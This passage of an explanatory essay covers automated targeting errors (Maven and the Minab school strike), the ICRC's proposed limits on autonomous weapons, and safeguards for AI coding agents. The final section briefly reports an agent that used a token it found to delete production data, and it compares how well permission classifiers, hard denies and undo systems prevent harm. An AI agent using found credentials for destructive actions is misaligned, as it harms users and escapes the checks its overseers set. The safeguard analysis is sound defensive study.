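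The account of the changes suggests that Maven now draws on different data as well as the old records. But in the month after the strike, Defense One (2026) described Maven as already cross-referencing public information with military databases to find targets. If so, the new ability to look for contradictions may matter more than the extra data, because public information that helps to nominate a target does not protect a school unless something also searches that information for reasons to drop the target.

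It is less clear whether notes like the analyst's are now accessible. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the main one, and the published accounts don't say whether anyone has since linked them.

The gain from a second source depends on how often it fails on the same sites as the first. Suppose the target database wrongly lists 2% of schools as military, and a public map omits 20% of schools. If the two errors are independent, both sources fail for 0.4% of schools. But both are more likely to fail on a new or remote school. If the map omits 60% of the schools that the database gets wrong, both fail for 1.2%, and the map catches only 40% of the database's errors. Minab was a favourable case, because the school had been there for years and had a website. A clinic that opened in a disused barracks last month might not have a website or appear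 on the map.

A cross-check also produces false alarms, since public maps contain mistakes and old entries. These are manageable if people only have to resolve the conflicts. If 5% of 1,000 targets came up for review and each took half an hour, one analyst could finish in 25 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to review all 1,000. But officials might dismiss the flags, as CNN's sources said they did with warnings about old intelligence before the strike.

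The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst accepts a flag and drops a target, the false label stays in the main record until someone changes it there, and a planner who works from that record without Maven will see it again. There are no public figures on how often the new checks catch a false label or raise a false alarm.

### The Red Cross position on weapons that target people

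A designer can also write a rule that doesn't need the difficult classification. The rule still depends on a description, but of something easier to measure than a person's status, such as the weapon's position or the time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed rules of this kind for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Neil Davison, an adviser in its legal division, explained part of the reasoning in a collection of papers from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). The laws of war bind the people who plan and carry out an attack, who can't transfer their duties to a machine. If a weapon searches a wide area for a long time without supervision, the commander "will not know exactly where and when an attack will take place" and so can't judge whether civilians will be there.

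In a position published in May 2021, the ICRC called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and also those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the rest it recommended several limits:

- The weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- It should operate only for a limited time, within a limited area and on a limited scale.
- Forces should use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
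- People should be able to supervise it, intervene and switch it off.

A weapon that is barred from targeting people doesn't have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer, or a surrendering soldier from one still fighting. Limiting its targets to objects that are military by nature similarly removes the need to classify buildings whose status depends on how people use them.

These rules would not prevent every error. The Patriot crew in 2003 believed they were firing at a missile, which is an object that is military by nature. The proposed ban also would not have covered the strike on Minab, because people approved the target.

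The usual objection to a ban on targeting people is that it also blocks lawful attacks. A soldier who is fighting is a legitimate target, so the ban, treated as a veto layer, has a false-alarm rate of 100% for lawful attacks on people. It would rule out countering snipers, one of the uses Arkin proposes. He would add that the ban could lead to more civilian deaths if the machine identifies people better than the soldier who replaces it. The loss of lawful attacks is real, but its size depends on whether a remote operator can make the attack instead. The argument about civilian deaths requires a machine that distinguishes civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

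### Limits on place and time

Area limits can reduce how many civilians a weapon examines, so that it fires at fewer of them even if its classifier stays the same. In a village where 98% of people are civilians, a weapon using the invented classifier that labels 5% of civilians "combatant" would fire at an average of 49 civilians for every 1,000 people it examined. In a cleared zone where one person in 1,000 is a civilian, it would fire at an average of one civilian for every 20,000 people it examined.

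That benefit lasts only while the zone stays clear, so an area limit also needs a time limit. Suppose a zone is empty of civilians when the weapon starts, and civilians then enter at random, one every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one has entered is about 5% after half an hour and 91% after a day. A commander's check that the zone is empty is therefore still useful for a 30-minute operation, but nearly worthless after a day.

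Area limits have the same drawback as the ban on human targets, since enemy soldiers don't stay in zones that are free of civilians. Armies that fight in towns would get little use from a weapon restricted to the open sea or a demilitarised strip. The limits are therefore most acceptable where they hinder armies least, which is also where the classifier has the fewest civilians to mistake for combatants.

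Even a limit on a weapon's location relies on a sensor. If the weapon's position estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of ten metres, a weapon that appears to be 30 metres inside the boundary will be outside it about once in 700 times. This error is much easier to manage than mistaking a farmer for a fighter, because engineers can measure it on a test range and allow for it by moving the boundary inwards.

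The boundary of a permitted zone usually comes from a record, which can be as out of date as a no-strike list. If someone had drawn a zone around the Minab naval compound from images taken before 2013, it would have included the building that became the school, and a weapon with perfect positioning could have stayed inside the zone and hit the school.

### Restricted permissions and reversible actions

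For software agents, the equivalent of an area limit is withholding access. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had worked only in staging, Railway would have rejected the deletion regardless of the agent's assumptions or the user's intent. The limit would have failed only if someone had issued the wrong token or put production data in staging.

Auto mode has a weaker version, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which it often got wrong, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs to the forbidden category.

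Such limits block useful work, and people remove them when they become a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A limit that the user can't lift, such as a token without access to production, would last longer, but it would also block the agent when the user wanted it to change production.

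Making actions reversible, as Railway's dashboard does by holding deletions for 48 hours, reduces the harm from each miss but doesn't prevent misses. Somebody still has to notice the mistake in time. Wu and colleagues' comparison included YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. On the 102 dangerous tasks, three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing.

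Undoing changes worked well when the agent recognised that something had gone wrong. That recognition is another classification, made by the same agent that caused the damage. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% when Caper's separate approver judged the effects before they became permanent. On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no check (21.2% against 19.7%), though the difference could be chance. Some of the SABER tasks involved sending passwords or keys to an outside server, which restoring files can't undo.
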